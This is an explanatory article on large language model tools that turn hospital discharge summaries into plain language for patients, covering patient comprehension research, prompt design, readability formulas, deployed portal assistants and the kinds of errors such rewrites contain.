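# AI tools that explain hospital discharge summaries to patients: how they work, what patients understand, and the risks

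## What patients are given at discharge, what they miss, and which AI tools they now meet

Patients leave the hospital with a written account of their stay and a list of instructions. Doctors write much of this paperwork for other doctors, and many patients misread it, forget it or never learn what it contains. Hospitals, software companies and researchers are now trying to address these problems with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and write or rewrite text on instruction. Some of these tools rewrite the hospital's account in plain language. Others answer patients' questions about it or quiz patients to check what they understood.

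### The documents

Three documents are easy to confuse, partly because a patient may receive all of them.

| Document | Who produces it | Main reader | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary (in much of Europe, a discharge letter) | A hospital doctor or a colleague on the ward team | The next clinician, often the patient's primary care doctor | Diagnoses, test results, treatment during the stay, follow-up plan |
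| Discharge instructions | The ward team | The patient | Medicines, self-care, activity, appointments, warning signs |
| After-visit summary | The hospital's records software, from text that clinicians type and data it already holds | The patient | The discharge instructions plus a medication list, appointment details and contact numbers |

Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, define the discharge summary as a clinical report of the hospital stay. April Liang, a hospital doctor at Stanford, told Stanford University (2026) that each one takes her 15 to 30 minutes to write. In the interviews behind *Primary Care Physicians’ Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries*, doctors, who are the summaries' intended readers, complained that hospitals often stop or change a medicine without giving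 a reason. One described patients who had come off a thyroid drug in the hospital and could not say why, so the doctor had to guess whether the change was deliberate or a mistake. An AI tool that works from such a summary can make the sentence about the thyroid drug easier to read, but it cannot supply the missing reason.

The after-visit summary is the discharge document patients are most likely to have. Austad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions*, examined 200 adult discharges from one New England hospital that uses Epic, the largest American supplier of records software. Epic's template prompts the clinician to explain the cause of admission, care at home, changes to medicines and reasons to seek help, and the software then adds the appointments. The instructions had a median length of under 200 words and an eighth-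 to ninth-grade reading level (ages 13 to 15). Two physicians rated the content and gave self-care advice the lowest marks, about half of a perfect score. Of the 100 patients who preferred a language other than English, eight received instructions in that language.

A UCSF (2025) letter supporting a project to generate discharge instructions with AI describes the opposite problem, an after-visit summary that is too long and inconsistently formatted. Both complaints can be fair, because a few sentences of personal advice can easily get lost among pages of medication tables and appointment details.

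### How patients came to read the clinical version

Discharge summaries used to pass mainly between clinicians, and patients who wanted a copy had to ask for one. This changed in the United States with the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016. Federal rules against "information blocking" took effect under the act in April 2021, and they bar hospitals and their software suppliers from unreasonably withholding electronic health information, with exceptions such as preventing harm. The rules covered discharge summaries from the start. Most hospitals comply by posting notes to a patient portal, the website or app where patients see their records, often as soon as the clinician signs them.

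The law gives patients access to the notes but does not require anyone to write them so patients can understand them. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia has shared its notes since 2021, but Stephon Proctor, one of its informatics leaders, said many families still struggle to understand them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CHOP goes live with Epic’s generative AI text tool*.

Anivarya Kumar and Matthew Engelhard of Duke University, speaking at Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds March 28, 2025* (2025), said that 71% of patients open their records to read clinicians' notes and that discharge summaries draw particular interest. They said this is because discharge instructions list actions, whereas the summary gives the context that makes sense of them.

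In Britain, general practitioners routinely receive the discharge letter. Official guidance recommends that patients get a copy too, but *Adult patient perspectives on receiving hospital discharge letters* (Weetman, Dale and colleagues, 2020) found that this was not standard practice.

### What patients miss

Many patients go home without fully understanding something as basic as why they were in the hospital. *Predictors for patients understanding reason for hospitalization* (Weerahandi, Ziaeian and colleagues, 2018) studied 377 people aged 65 or over who had gone home from one American teaching hospital after heart failure, pneumonia or acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a closely related emergency). Within a week of discharge, interviewers telephoned the patients or their caregivers and asked for the reason for the stay. Only 59.8% showed complete understanding, even though the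 marking was generous enough to give "weak heart" full credit for heart failure. The study excluded anyone who seemed delirious or failed a short mental-status test, so the figure for all older patients is probably lower.

Patients have more trouble with medicines than with most other parts of their discharge instructions. The meta-analysis *Discharge instruction comprehension by older adults in the emergency department* (2024) combined seven studies of older people sent home from emergency departments. About 81% understood the advice on self-care and 76% the follow-up plan, but only 41% understood the instructions about their medicines. An emergency visit differs from a week on a ward, so these percentages may not apply exactly to inpatients, but there is similar evidence for them. In *Shared decision making and experiences of patients with long-term conditions*, a third of the 254 hospital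 patients whose medicines for their main long-term illness had been changed did not know about the change.

The way staff deliver the instructions may matter too. *Patient Discharge Instructions in the Emergency Department and Their Effects on Comprehension* (Hoek, Anker and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 51 studies of emergency patients and of parents who had brought in a child. On average, people correctly recalled 47% of instructions that they had only heard, 58% when they also had them in writing and 67% when they had seen a video. Results varied widely (from 8% to 94% for spoken instructions alone), and the differences between the averages were not statistically significant. In some of the reviewed studies, simpler written instructions improved recall, which is encouraging for anyone building a rewriting tool.

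Hoek and colleagues also cite evidence that patients with low health literacy understood less of their discharge instructions. Health literacy is a person's ability to find, understand and use health information. Kumar and Engelhard associated limited health literacy with more hospital admissions and readmissions, missed medication, higher costs and higher mortality. These are correlations, and poverty or poor health could account for part of them. Estimates of how common the problem is depend on the threshold used. The Duke speakers said nine in ten adults have limited health literacy. *Evaluating the impact of easy-to-understand patient letters after discharge* (Riemenschneider, Rettich and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of Germany's population has considerable difficulty with health information.

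Patients are often unaware of what they have missed. In one of the studies that Hoek and colleagues reviewed, 93% of parents thought they understood what they were told about their child's diagnosis, yet 22% recalled it incorrectly. When researchers in a Dubai emergency department asked people to rate their own understanding, only 4% to 8% rated it as poor (*Patient-Reported Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*). It is therefore useful to distinguish measured comprehension (what readers get right on a test) from perceived comprehension (how well they say they understood), because a tool can raise perceived comprehension with little effect on measured comprehension.

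Medical vocabulary probably doesn't explain all of this. Weerahandi and colleagues found that patients whose instructions gave the diagnosis in jargon were more likely to understand it than other patients (70.5% against 56.3%), though the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for other factors, such as the diagnosis and the patient's education. The type of ward team mattered more. Only 43% of patients understood their diagnosis under teams without trainee doctors, compared with 71% under cardiology teams, and the researchers suspect that repeated conversations at the bedside explain some of the gap.

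This is weak evidence against plain language, because the study looked at a single line of the instructions, the researchers decided which words counted as jargon, and the sample was too small to settle the point. But it suggests that patients don't learn what happened to them from the document alone. Sometimes they recall very little from conversations either. In *Investigating discharge communication for chronic disease patients in three hospitals in India*, just 3% of 546 patients remembered hearing about all of the essentials (ongoing treatment, medicines, lifestyle and follow-up).

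### What an LLM does when it rewrites a summary

An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software gives the model the discharge summary and a prompt, which consists of written instructions and may include examples. The model uses both to calculate how probable each possible next token is. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the plain-language version is finished.

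Suppose a cardiologist has written "PCI with DES to LAD, DAPT x 12 months." Similar abbreviations appear many times in the model's training text, so it can produce something like "Doctors opened a blocked artery in your heart and put in a small tube, called a stent, to keep it open. Take two medicines that prevent blood clots for 12 months." This is an improvement, but the basic process has no step that checks that each fact was carried over. The model could omit the 12 months. It could also name aspirin and clopidogrel, a very common pair after this procedure, when this patient takes a different pair. Researchers call such an unsupported statement a hallucination, and it would read as smoothly as the rest. *Artificial intelligence model makes doctors notes more patient friendly*, from the New York hospital system NYU Langone, warns that AI summaries may be inaccurate and says that they should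 assist clinicians, not replace them.

### Who controls the text

The tools differ most in who, if anyone, reads the output before the patient does.

Epic's AI Text Assistant lets doctors and nurses adjust the length, format and simplicity of their own writing with a click, according to Epic's *AI for Clinicians*. Hackensack Meridian Health's *New AI Tools in Epic to Streamline Clinical Workflows* (2026) tells staff in New Jersey that they can use it on messages, notes and patient instructions, for example to simplify jargon. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia announced that it had gone live with the tool on November 18, 2025 (Gamble, 2025, *Children's Hospital of Philadelphia Goes Live With Epic's AI Text Assistant*). Proctor said the hospital also wanted to remove stigmatizing language from its notes.

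Other functions write new text for patients. Epic's feature list (2025) includes writing patient instructions from clinical notes. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, Epic's software drafts plain-language messages about test results, and clinicians can review and edit these messages before patients see them.

Other products draft the discharge summary itself for clinicians. Epic offers one, and Stanford built its own, MedAgentBrief, and has deployed it on a 24-bed unit. These tools affect patients' understanding only indirectly, because a patient could end up reading an AI simplification of an AI draft. If the doctor misses a mistake in the draft, the simplification will probably repeat it.

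A portal assistant answers the patient directly, without a clinician approving each reply. Epic says its assistant, Emmie, can refer to visit notes, lab results and past messages in the patient's chart. Sutter Health in California was the first to launch the conversational version, in March 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Reid Health (2026) followed on May 12, and Epic announced another adopter in August in *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026).

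Sutter Health offers all its patients an AI assistant called *Emmie*. It can summarize anything they can already see in their chart, which should include a discharge summary once the hospital has released it. It cannot see records from hospitals outside Sutter. Sutter says that Emmie does not diagnose or give personalized medical advice, and warns that it sometimes makes mistakes. Clinicians do not see the conversations, so a wrong answer may well go unnoticed unless the patient mentions it to someone. The limits vary between health systems. Reid Health's *MyReid Patient Portal* offers some patients a symptom checker, also called Emmie, which may advise them to stay at home or seek emergency care.

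Oracle (2026), another large supplier of records software, announced on August 12 that its competing AI-powered patient portal was generally available in the United States. Patients can ask it for plain-language explanations of diagnoses, test results and treatment options. Oracle says that safeguards stop the system from giving diagnoses or medical advice, and that a visual bar marks AI-generated text, which includes source citations.

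None of these announcements includes a measurement of what patients understood. Fierce Healthcare reported only workload benefits for Emmie: more than 1,000 hours of call-center time saved over 10 months at Ochsner Health, and 73% fewer billing messages at Community Health Network. The conversational version had not been live anywhere for 10 months, so the Ochsner figure presumably includes older functions.

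Patients can also bypass the hospital and give the document to a general chatbot. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare and Microsoft's Copilot Health all launched in early 2026, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026). The patient decides what the model sees and what to ask it, and the hospital may never know about the exchange. An Epic director told TechTarget that Emmie is more accurate and safer because it always draws on the patient's chart. The claim is plausible, since someone who pastes in one page of a summary leaves out the rest, but Epic competes with these chatbots and has an interest in making it.

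Research teams have built systems in which the AI asks the questions and the patient answers. The model draws questions from the patient's discharge document, checks the replies and explains whatever the patient got wrong. The approach is adapted from teach-back, in which a clinician asks patients to explain their instructions in their own words.

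## Producing a plain-language version: source text, prompt, reading level and layout

A team that builds a rewriting tool has to decide which parts of the record to give the model, what to ask for in the prompt, whether to include examples, how simple and how long the text should be, and how to lay it out. Researchers have tested some of these choices, mostly on a few dozen documents and with doctors as judges. Their results are enough to rule out some bad designs but not to identify the best one.

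### Choosing the source text

Giving the model the whole discharge summary is easiest, but it may then try to explain every lab table and imaging finding. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (Rust, Frings and colleagues, 2025) used only four sections from each of 20 German cardiology summaries: the diagnoses, the narrative of the stay, the medicines and the recommendations. The researchers considered these the most relevant to patients, and leaving out detailed test results also made patients harder to identify. *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* (Reimann, Haug and colleagues, 2026) made a similar selection from 64 reports by a German clinic for older people at risk of falls.

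Giving the model only part of the record has its own risk, because the model can't pass on details it wasn't given. In *Large language models improve readability and quality of patient-facing after-visit summaries*, Kviatkovsky and colleagues (2026) gave two models only the hospital course, the doctor's narrative of the stay, and asked for a complete after-visit summary with recommendations tailored to the patient. If the narrative didn't mention a follow-up appointment or a changed dose, the model could only leave it out or invent it.

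Removing details from a summary can also cause errors. The doctors who supplied summaries to Rust and colleagues first deleted names, hospital names and dates of surgery to protect privacy. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in the study, then presented some old diagnoses as current. A doctor who reviewed the output objected that two of a patient's vessels "WERE blocked, not ARE blocked." The researchers suspect that the missing dates caused these errors. If so, a hospital tool that keeps the dates should make them less often.

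A sensible minimum would be the dated diagnoses, the narrative, the full medication list with changes marked, the follow-up plan and the warning signs. Ordinary software can copy the medication table and appointments from the record, as it already does for the after-visit summary, so the model only has to explain the rest.

### Writing the prompt

The prompt has to tell the model to change the wording and also tell it what to leave alone. The supplement to *A Reproducible Framework for Safe LLM-Based Simplification of ICU Discharge Summaries* contains unusually detailed prompts for patients leaving intensive care. They tell the model to do the following:

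- Copy every diagnosis, drug name and number exactly.
- Preserve every "no," "not" and "without."
- Add nothing that is missing from the original.
- Keep all follow-up details and emergency instructions.
- Reword mainly the narrative and the instructions, for example by changing "ambulating" to "walking."

The exact-copying rule lets a simple program search the output for each drug name and dose. But it also limits what the patient gains, because the prompt allows at most two explanations of diagnoses in the whole document. A patient with four unfamiliar diagnoses will find at least two unexplained.

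Rust and colleagues instead asked the model to avoid technical terms altogether and to explain medical concepts in enough detail for someone with no medical knowledge. Some of the doctors who judged the results welcomed the explanations, but one doubted that translating the jargon would be enough for a patient without background knowledge. Another thought "a different heartbeat" was too superficial a substitute for atrial flutter. It's probably best to keep the medical term and explain it beside the first mention, because patients may need the exact name when they see another doctor or look up the condition.

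A prompt can also divide the work into stages. In one of the intensive care prompts, the model first lists the medical facts in each section, then translates the jargon, writes the new version and compares it with the original. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. The final comparison may catch some omissions, but a model that misread the original once could easily misread it again.

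Another choice is whether to send the summary whole or in sections. Rust and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-4o. It either rewrote the whole text at once or received the four sections one after another in the same chat, where the earlier sections and its rewrites of them remained available. Twelve doctors compared the rewrites with the originals. Three doctors rated each rewrite, giving 60 ratings per method.

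| | Whole text at once | Section by section |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors agreed it was correct | 85% | 80% |
| Doctors agreed it was complete | 78% | 92% |
| Doctors agreed it was harmless | 83% | 88% |
| Doctors agreed patients could understand it | 88% | 97% |
| Median length (originals: 287 words) | 382 words | 866 words |

Rewriting the text section by section seems to preserve more because the model has to write something about every part and is less likely to compress. The most important difference was that medicine doses went missing only when the model rewrote the whole text at once.

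The section-by-section versions were about three times as long as the originals, and a longer text has more room for errors. Working section by section also limits context. If the diagnoses come first, the model has to explain them before it receives the account of what happened to the patient.

These explanations are plausible, but the numbers are too small to confirm them. Correctness differed by only three ratings out of 60. Completeness differed by eight, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The researchers also ran each prompt only once per summary, although the same prompt can produce different text each time.

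Section-by-section prompting is the better starting point, perhaps with a word limit for each section, because a patient can see that a text is too long but may not be able to tell that a dose is missing. In *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* (2026), two rehabilitation physicians gave the highest median scores to section-based discharge reports from a newer model, GPT-5.2. This is only weak support, because the differences between prompting methods were not significant and the reports were for clinicians, not patients.

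### Adding examples

Researchers call a prompt without examples "zero-shot" and one with a few examples "few-shot." Examples are useful because a good tone or the right amount of detail is easier to show than to describe. They also make the prompt longer, and the model may copy their faults. One of the intensive care prompts has three examples, all of them rewrites by GPT-4o. If those rewrites tend to drop warning signs, the new ones may well do the same.

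Reimann and colleagues wrote a prompt that contained general instructions and four examples, which the first author wrote by hand, and ended with a blank template for the model to fill in. After trying several other models, they chose Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Gemma 3 is open, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers.

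The comparison was more demanding than most because two doctors also wrote plain-language versions of the same reports. Each doctor rewrote 32 reports using the same blank template, taking roughly half an hour per report, compared with about three minutes for the model. The judges were 64 people aged 65 to 91 without medical training, a sports scientist who worked with older patients, and a geriatrician. They didn't know who had written which version.

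The older people preferred the AI versions, giving them an average of 17.3 points out of 20, against 15.0 for the doctors' versions. The sports scientist also scored the AI versions higher (17.9 against 16.8). The geriatrician scored the doctors' versions slightly higher (14.5 against 13.9), but that difference was not significant. Both professionals found the doctors' versions more complete.

The doctors' texts averaged about 2,500 characters, compared with 1,500 for the AI's. The doctors had no length limit, while the model's prompt encouraged brevity, so the study partly compares long texts with short ones. It therefore doesn't show that AI explains medicine better than doctors do.

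The researchers then looked for serious omissions in the 48 AI versions that at least one professional had rated as less complete. Three of these, about one in twenty of all 64 reports, left out crucial information. One omitted a recommendation for an MRI scan, and two omitted a referral to the hospital. The older people who preferred the AI versions were judging clarity, tone and content without checking the text against the record, so they could hardly have objected to these omissions. An automated comparison of meaning didn't help much either, because on average the AI versions passed the researchers' threshold for similarity to the original reports despite the missing referrals.

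The study shows that a few examples and a template can be enough to produce text that older readers like, but not how much the examples contributed, because the researchers did not run the final model without them. *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports* (Tasneem, van der Pol and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It compared five models on 100 radiology reports. Radiologists rated GPT-4, which received examples, as the most accurate (98%), but they were much more willing to give patients the summaries from two Gemini models without supervision. The Gemini prompt had no examples and told the model to consider what makes a good lay summary and then write one. Each model received the style of prompt that had suited it best in a pilot, so the results can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

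A hospital can find out whether including examples in the prompt helps its own tool by running the same model on the same summaries with and without them. The examples should include difficult cases, such as a stopped medicine or a pending test result, because examples of simple discharges give the model little guidance on handling difficult ones.

### Setting the reading level

The American Medical Association and the National Institutes of Health recommend writing patient materials at or below a sixth-grade level (ages 11 to 12), a target that is easy to include in a prompt. Shafau, Wahl and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Adherence to Targeted 5th-Grade Readability Standards*, found that asking for a fifth-grade level made models' answers substantially more readable, though the improvement varied by model. A vaguer request can make text harder to read. In one study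 included in the review by Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues (2026), *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, researchers asked GPT-3.5, a much older model, to rewrite hand clinic letters so that patients could understand them, and the average reading level rose from grade 9 to grade 11.

Models often miss the target reading level even when the prompt specifies it. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies and found that models had particular trouble reaching the lower grade levels. Rust and colleagues asked for simple language but not a specific grade, and lowered their summaries from college level to about tenth grade. They suspect that very dense originals are hard to simplify further without losing information.

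More specific instructions may help. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes a prompt for diabetes information that sets a sixth-grade reading level and lists about 30 word substitutions. A hospital could ask its clinicians to approve such a list once and then reuse it. The tool could also offer several reading levels, since models can adapt to their readers. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) reports that two models wrote more complex explanations for people with more education. Someone would have to check each extra version, though.

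Most English-language studies measure the result with the Flesch-Kincaid grade formula, which grew out of work on reading materials for US Navy personnel:

**Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59**

Longer sentences and longer words raise the grade. Take an invented line from a discharge summary:

> The patient was admitted with worsening heart failure and should discontinue ibuprofen because of declining renal function.

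This is one sentence of 17 words and 34 syllables. The formula gives 0.39 × 17 + 11.8 × 2 − 15.59 = 14.6, which is college level. A plain-language version might be:

> Your heart failure got worse, so you came to the hospital. Stop taking ibuprofen. Your kidneys are getting weaker, and this drug can harm them.

The text now has three sentences, with 25 words and 35 syllables in total. That averages 8.33 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word, so the grade is 0.39 × 8.33 + 11.8 × 1.4 − 15.59 = 4.2.

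If the model mistakenly writes "Start taking ibuprofen" instead of "Stop taking ibuprofen," the error is dangerous because ibuprofen can worsen both heart failure and kidney disease. But the reading grade stays the same, because "start" and "stop" each have one syllable. If the model leaves out the ibuprofen instruction, the text scores as slightly easier to read.

| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade |
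|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 1 | 34 | 14.6 |
| Plain-language version | 25 | 3 | 35 | 4.2 |
| Same, with "start" instead of "stop" | 25 | 3 | 35 | 4.2 |
| Same, without the advice about ibuprofen | 16 | 2 | 22 | 3.8 |

The formula doesn't measure meaning, so it can't detect even a dangerous error of this kind. It is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. "Heart failure" counts as two easy words, though some patients will think it means their heart has stopped. "Ibuprofen" counts as hard because it has four syllables, though many people have it at home. A tool that optimizes only for the grade might replace the drug's name with "pain pill," which is shorter but much less useful to the patient.

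Readability software may treat a bulleted list without periods as one very long sentence, and different programs count syllables differently. The formula is also specific to English. Rust and colleagues used three German formulas, and researchers working in French need a different one.

In another study that Sheldon and colleagues reviewed, patient representatives said they understood AI-simplified clinic letters much better than the originals, although most of the readability formulas showed no significant change. This result reflects only perceived comprehension, but it suggests that formulas can miss improvements as well as errors. The formulas are most useful for catching obvious failures, such as a "plain" version that still reads like a journal article.

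### Length and layout

The length of the output depends on whether the tool is meant to simplify or summarize. Simplifying keeps all the content and changes the wording, while summarizing also leaves some content out. The two tasks need different prompts, and problems arise when a team asks for one but expects the other. According to *Transforming Discharge Summaries Into Patient-Friendly Language & Format Using GPT-4*, GPT-4 cut discharge summaries at NYU Langone from an average of 1,520 words to 338, which meant omitting content. Rust and colleagues asked for a detailed answer and got texts longer than the originals.

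A short text is easier to finish, but explanations add length. In the ibuprofen example, the plain version is eight words longer than the original, mainly because it explains why the patient should stop the drug. A reasonable compromise is to begin with a few lines on what the patient must do and put the longer explanation below. The prompt can then list the items that any shortened version must keep. Reimann and colleagues suggest referrals, follow-up tests, changes to medicines and safety advice.

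Layout is the easiest part to control. Gemma followed Reimann's template in all 64 cases without manual correction. The intensive care prompts specify three to eight bullet points about the stay, each with one idea and preferably no more than 15 words. They also specify short labels for appointments, such as "Who," "When," "Where" and "Phone," and instructions written as direct actions, such as "Call your doctor if." A fixed layout makes checking easier, because a reviewer always knows where to find the medicines and can see when a field is empty. But bullets can separate an instruction from its reason; for example, "Stop ibuprofen" may end up in one list and the patient's kidney problems in another.

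Researchers often assess layout and wording together using the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), a checklist from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The version for printed materials covers understandability and actionability. The understandability items include whether the text makes its purpose clear, uses everyday language, defines medical terms, and divides information into short sections with informative headings. The actionability items include whether the text identifies at least one thing the reader can do and breaks actions into clear steps. The rater marks "agree" or "disagree" for each item and skips any that don't apply. The score is the percentage of applicable items marked "agree."

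The rater is usually a health professional rather than a patient. An understandability score of 80% therefore means that someone with professional training thought the text had 80% of the features that ought to make it understandable, not that patients understood 80% of it. Krenn and colleagues found the same limitation in the wider literature, where only experts had judged whether the simplified materials were understandable. The checklist also doesn't test accuracy. "Start taking ibuprofen" would probably score well even if it were wrong, because it is in plain language and tells the reader exactly what to do.

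Kviatkovsky and colleagues used PEMAT to compare after-visit summaries written by doctors and AI. They collected the summaries doctors had written for 50 adults discharged from one hospital medicine service in 2023. They then asked Microsoft Copilot, running GPT-4, and a small version of Google's Gemma to each write a summary for every patient at a sixth-grade reading level. Five physicians rated the summaries without knowing which were written by doctors and which by AI.

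| | Doctors | Copilot | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMAT understandability | 66.1% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| PEMAT actionability | 56.7% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Rated "no potential for harm" | 80% | 96% | 90% |

Both models scored clearly higher than the doctors on both parts of PEMAT. More surprisingly, raters saw potential for harm in a fifth of the doctors' summaries. For Copilot the difference from the doctors was statistically significant. The alternative to an AI text is often one that a person wrote in a hurry.

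But the study probably overstates the models' advantage. The researchers asked the models for jargon-free, patient-centered text, which is close to what the checklist measures, while the doctors had been writing for ordinary clinical use. Each of the five physicians also rated a different set of ten charts, so there is no way to tell whether a second rater would have agreed. The gap in PEMAT scores was smaller than in the earlier NYU study, in which the AI versions scored 81% for understandability and the originals 13% (Applied Clinical Trials, 2024). The originals in that study were full discharge summaries, which aren't written for patients, so the after-visit summaries are the fairer comparison.

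### Generating the text

Besides the prompt, a few technical settings affect the output. The most important is temperature, which controls how often the software picks a word other than the most probable one. A higher temperature makes the text more varied. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* used 0.7 for ChatGPT, and Tasneem and colleagues used between 0.5 and 1.0 for their five models. Variety has little value in discharge instructions, so a low setting seems safer. It makes the output more repeatable and easier to test, although the model can still repeat the same mistake.

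The ChatGPT study also used a setting that discourages the model from reusing words. This could be harmful here, because patients are better off when the text calls a medicine by the same name every time.

Teams should also check the maximum length, because a limit that is too low can cut off the end of the document, where the follow-up advice often appears. They should record the exact model version and repeat their tests whenever it changes. When Reimann and colleagues informally tried the newer Gemma 4, the three crucial omissions disappeared, but an update could also introduce new errors.

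### Where the model runs

Discharge summaries contain some of the most sensitive information a hospital holds. If the model runs on an outside company's computers, the hospital has to send the company that information and rely on it to protect the data. Privacy laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation in Europe and HIPAA in the United States, restrict how hospitals may do this. Running the model on the hospital's own computers avoids the transfer and lets the hospital decide when to update the model. Reimann and colleagues ran theirs on a single graphics card, and such a system can work entirely offline.

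There are other ways to protect the data. Kviatkovsky and colleagues used a HIPAA-compliant version of Copilot. Carenzo and colleagues, who generated discharge summaries for clinicians, used GPT-4 within the secure data environment of a London hospital group. Hospitals can also remove identifying details before sending anything out, as in *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* (2026). Rust and colleagues had doctors do this by hand, but say that doing so in everyday care would be impractical and would cancel out the time saved.

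Automatic removal works only if the software finds the details. In *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland, where rules prevent staff from sending patient data to outside AI services. The best model scored 0.34 at finding names, dates, addresses and similar information, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed details and false alarms. An older, much smaller type of language model that the hospital had trained for the task scored 0.94.

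Xu and colleagues also had the six models produce patient-friendly versions of 14 French discharge letters from the internal medicine department, and two clinicians rated the results. The clinicians were dissatisfied with the readability and very dissatisfied with the tone. They gave better marks for completeness, safety and the accuracy of the diagnoses, but poor ones for the treatment plan and the instructions to patients. None of the models improved on the original letters when measured with a French readability formula, and some of the output was harder to read. The two models with extra medical training generally did worse than the rest.

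The German study weakens this case against small models. Reimann's model had 27 billion parameters, only slightly more than the largest one in Lausanne, and its readers preferred it to doctors. Kviatkovsky's Gemma was far smaller than either and scored as well as Copilot. Size alone can't explain the difference. Xu and colleagues gave their models no examples, whereas Reimann and colleagues provided four and spent time refining the prompt. The models, languages, source documents and judges also differed. Kviatkovsky's Gemma worked from only the hospital course, which is a simpler task than rewriting an entire letter.

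Xu and colleagues recommend that each hospital test a model on the hospital's own documents before using it. They argue that even a small test can be enough to reject a model that makes serious mistakes. A small test is much less useful for approving a model. If a model drops a crucial instruction from 3 in every 64 documents, as Reimann's did, about half of 14-letter tests would show no such omission.

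## Checking the plain version against the record: omissions, inventions and misleading simplifications

A reviewer has to compare the plain-language version with the discharge summary in both directions, checking each item in the summary to find what the model left out and each sentence in the plain version to find what the model added or changed. Both checks can miss a sentence that matches the record but still gives the patient the wrong idea.

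### The kinds of error

Suppose a patient goes home after pneumonia with these invented lines in her discharge summary:

> Community-acquired pneumonia, IV ceftriaxone completed. Home furosemide resumed. Moderate aortic stenosis, stable. CT chest: incidental 6 mm nodule, repeat CT in 6 months.

Ceftriaxone is an antibiotic, furosemide is a "water pill" that makes the body pass more urine, and aortic stenosis is a narrowed heart valve. A model could get this wrong in at least five ways.

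| Error | In the plain version | How a checker can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing about the repeat CT scan | Tick off each item in the summary |
| Invented statement | "You came to the hospital with chest pain." | Look for the source of each sentence |
| Altered fact | "You have a severely narrowed heart valve." | Compare doses, dates, negatives and words of degree |
| Misplaced fact | Ceftriaxone among the medicines to take at home | Compare with the discharge medication list |
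| Misleading simplification | "We gave you water pills for heart problems." | Ask what a patient would conclude, then compare that with the summary |

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a paper on Stanford's drafting tool, sorts errors into only two categories, omissions and hallucinations (errors of commission). Invented, altered and misplaced facts all count as hallucinations in this sense, since the source doesn't support them. Separating the three still helps, because a checker finds each in a different way.

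Altered facts are hard to spot because most of the sentence is right. The valve error in the table is based on a real one in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, where an AI summary written for doctors changed a patient's aortic stenosis from "moderate" to "severe." The model can also report an event correctly but invent the reason for it. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated record attributed a higher dose of diabetes medicine to worsening control. According to the record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control. A checker who only confirmed the new dose would miss this error, and the patient would go home believing their diabetes was getting worse.

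Abbreviations cause similar trouble. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate, and a sentence can make sense with any of the three. In a trial described in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), an AI model drafted 58 documents for a children's emergency department. The doctors who edited the drafts removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations.

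Misleading simplifications are the hardest to find, since each word may be defensible. For example, a tool might write "We gave you water pills for heart problems" when the staff had only continued a patient's usual furosemide tablets. Furosemide is a water pill, people do take it for heart problems, and the hospital did give it to her. But she could easily conclude that her heart had failed during the stay, because "heart problems" replaces a precise term with an everyday phrase that can mean anything from a stable valve condition to an emergency. "You kept taking your usual water pill, furosemide" is just as simple and avoids the problem.

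A program that searches for drug names and doses would miss the misleading sentence. A busy doctor might miss it too, because someone who already knows what happened tends to read the sentence correctly. It's probably more effective to have someone without medical training read the plain version and explain what happened in the hospital, then have a clinician compare that explanation with the record.

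### The New York University study

The water pill sentence is adapted from a reviewer's complaint in Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024), *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*. The researchers knew of no earlier published test of a current LLM on this task with real patients' notes. Because the study used the mid-2023 version of GPT-4, its results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what models can do, but its methods and difficulties are still instructive.

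The team asked NYU Langone's council of patients and families what makes a discharge summary patient-friendly. They then chose eight elements to keep: the admission and discharge dates, the reason for admission, the history of the illness, the hospital course, the diagnoses, the procedures and the name of the discharging doctor. They dropped the billing and coding table, the source of admission, the diagnostic studies, the admitting doctor and the patient's condition at discharge. The output was a single page of questions, such as "What brought me to the hospital," and their answers.

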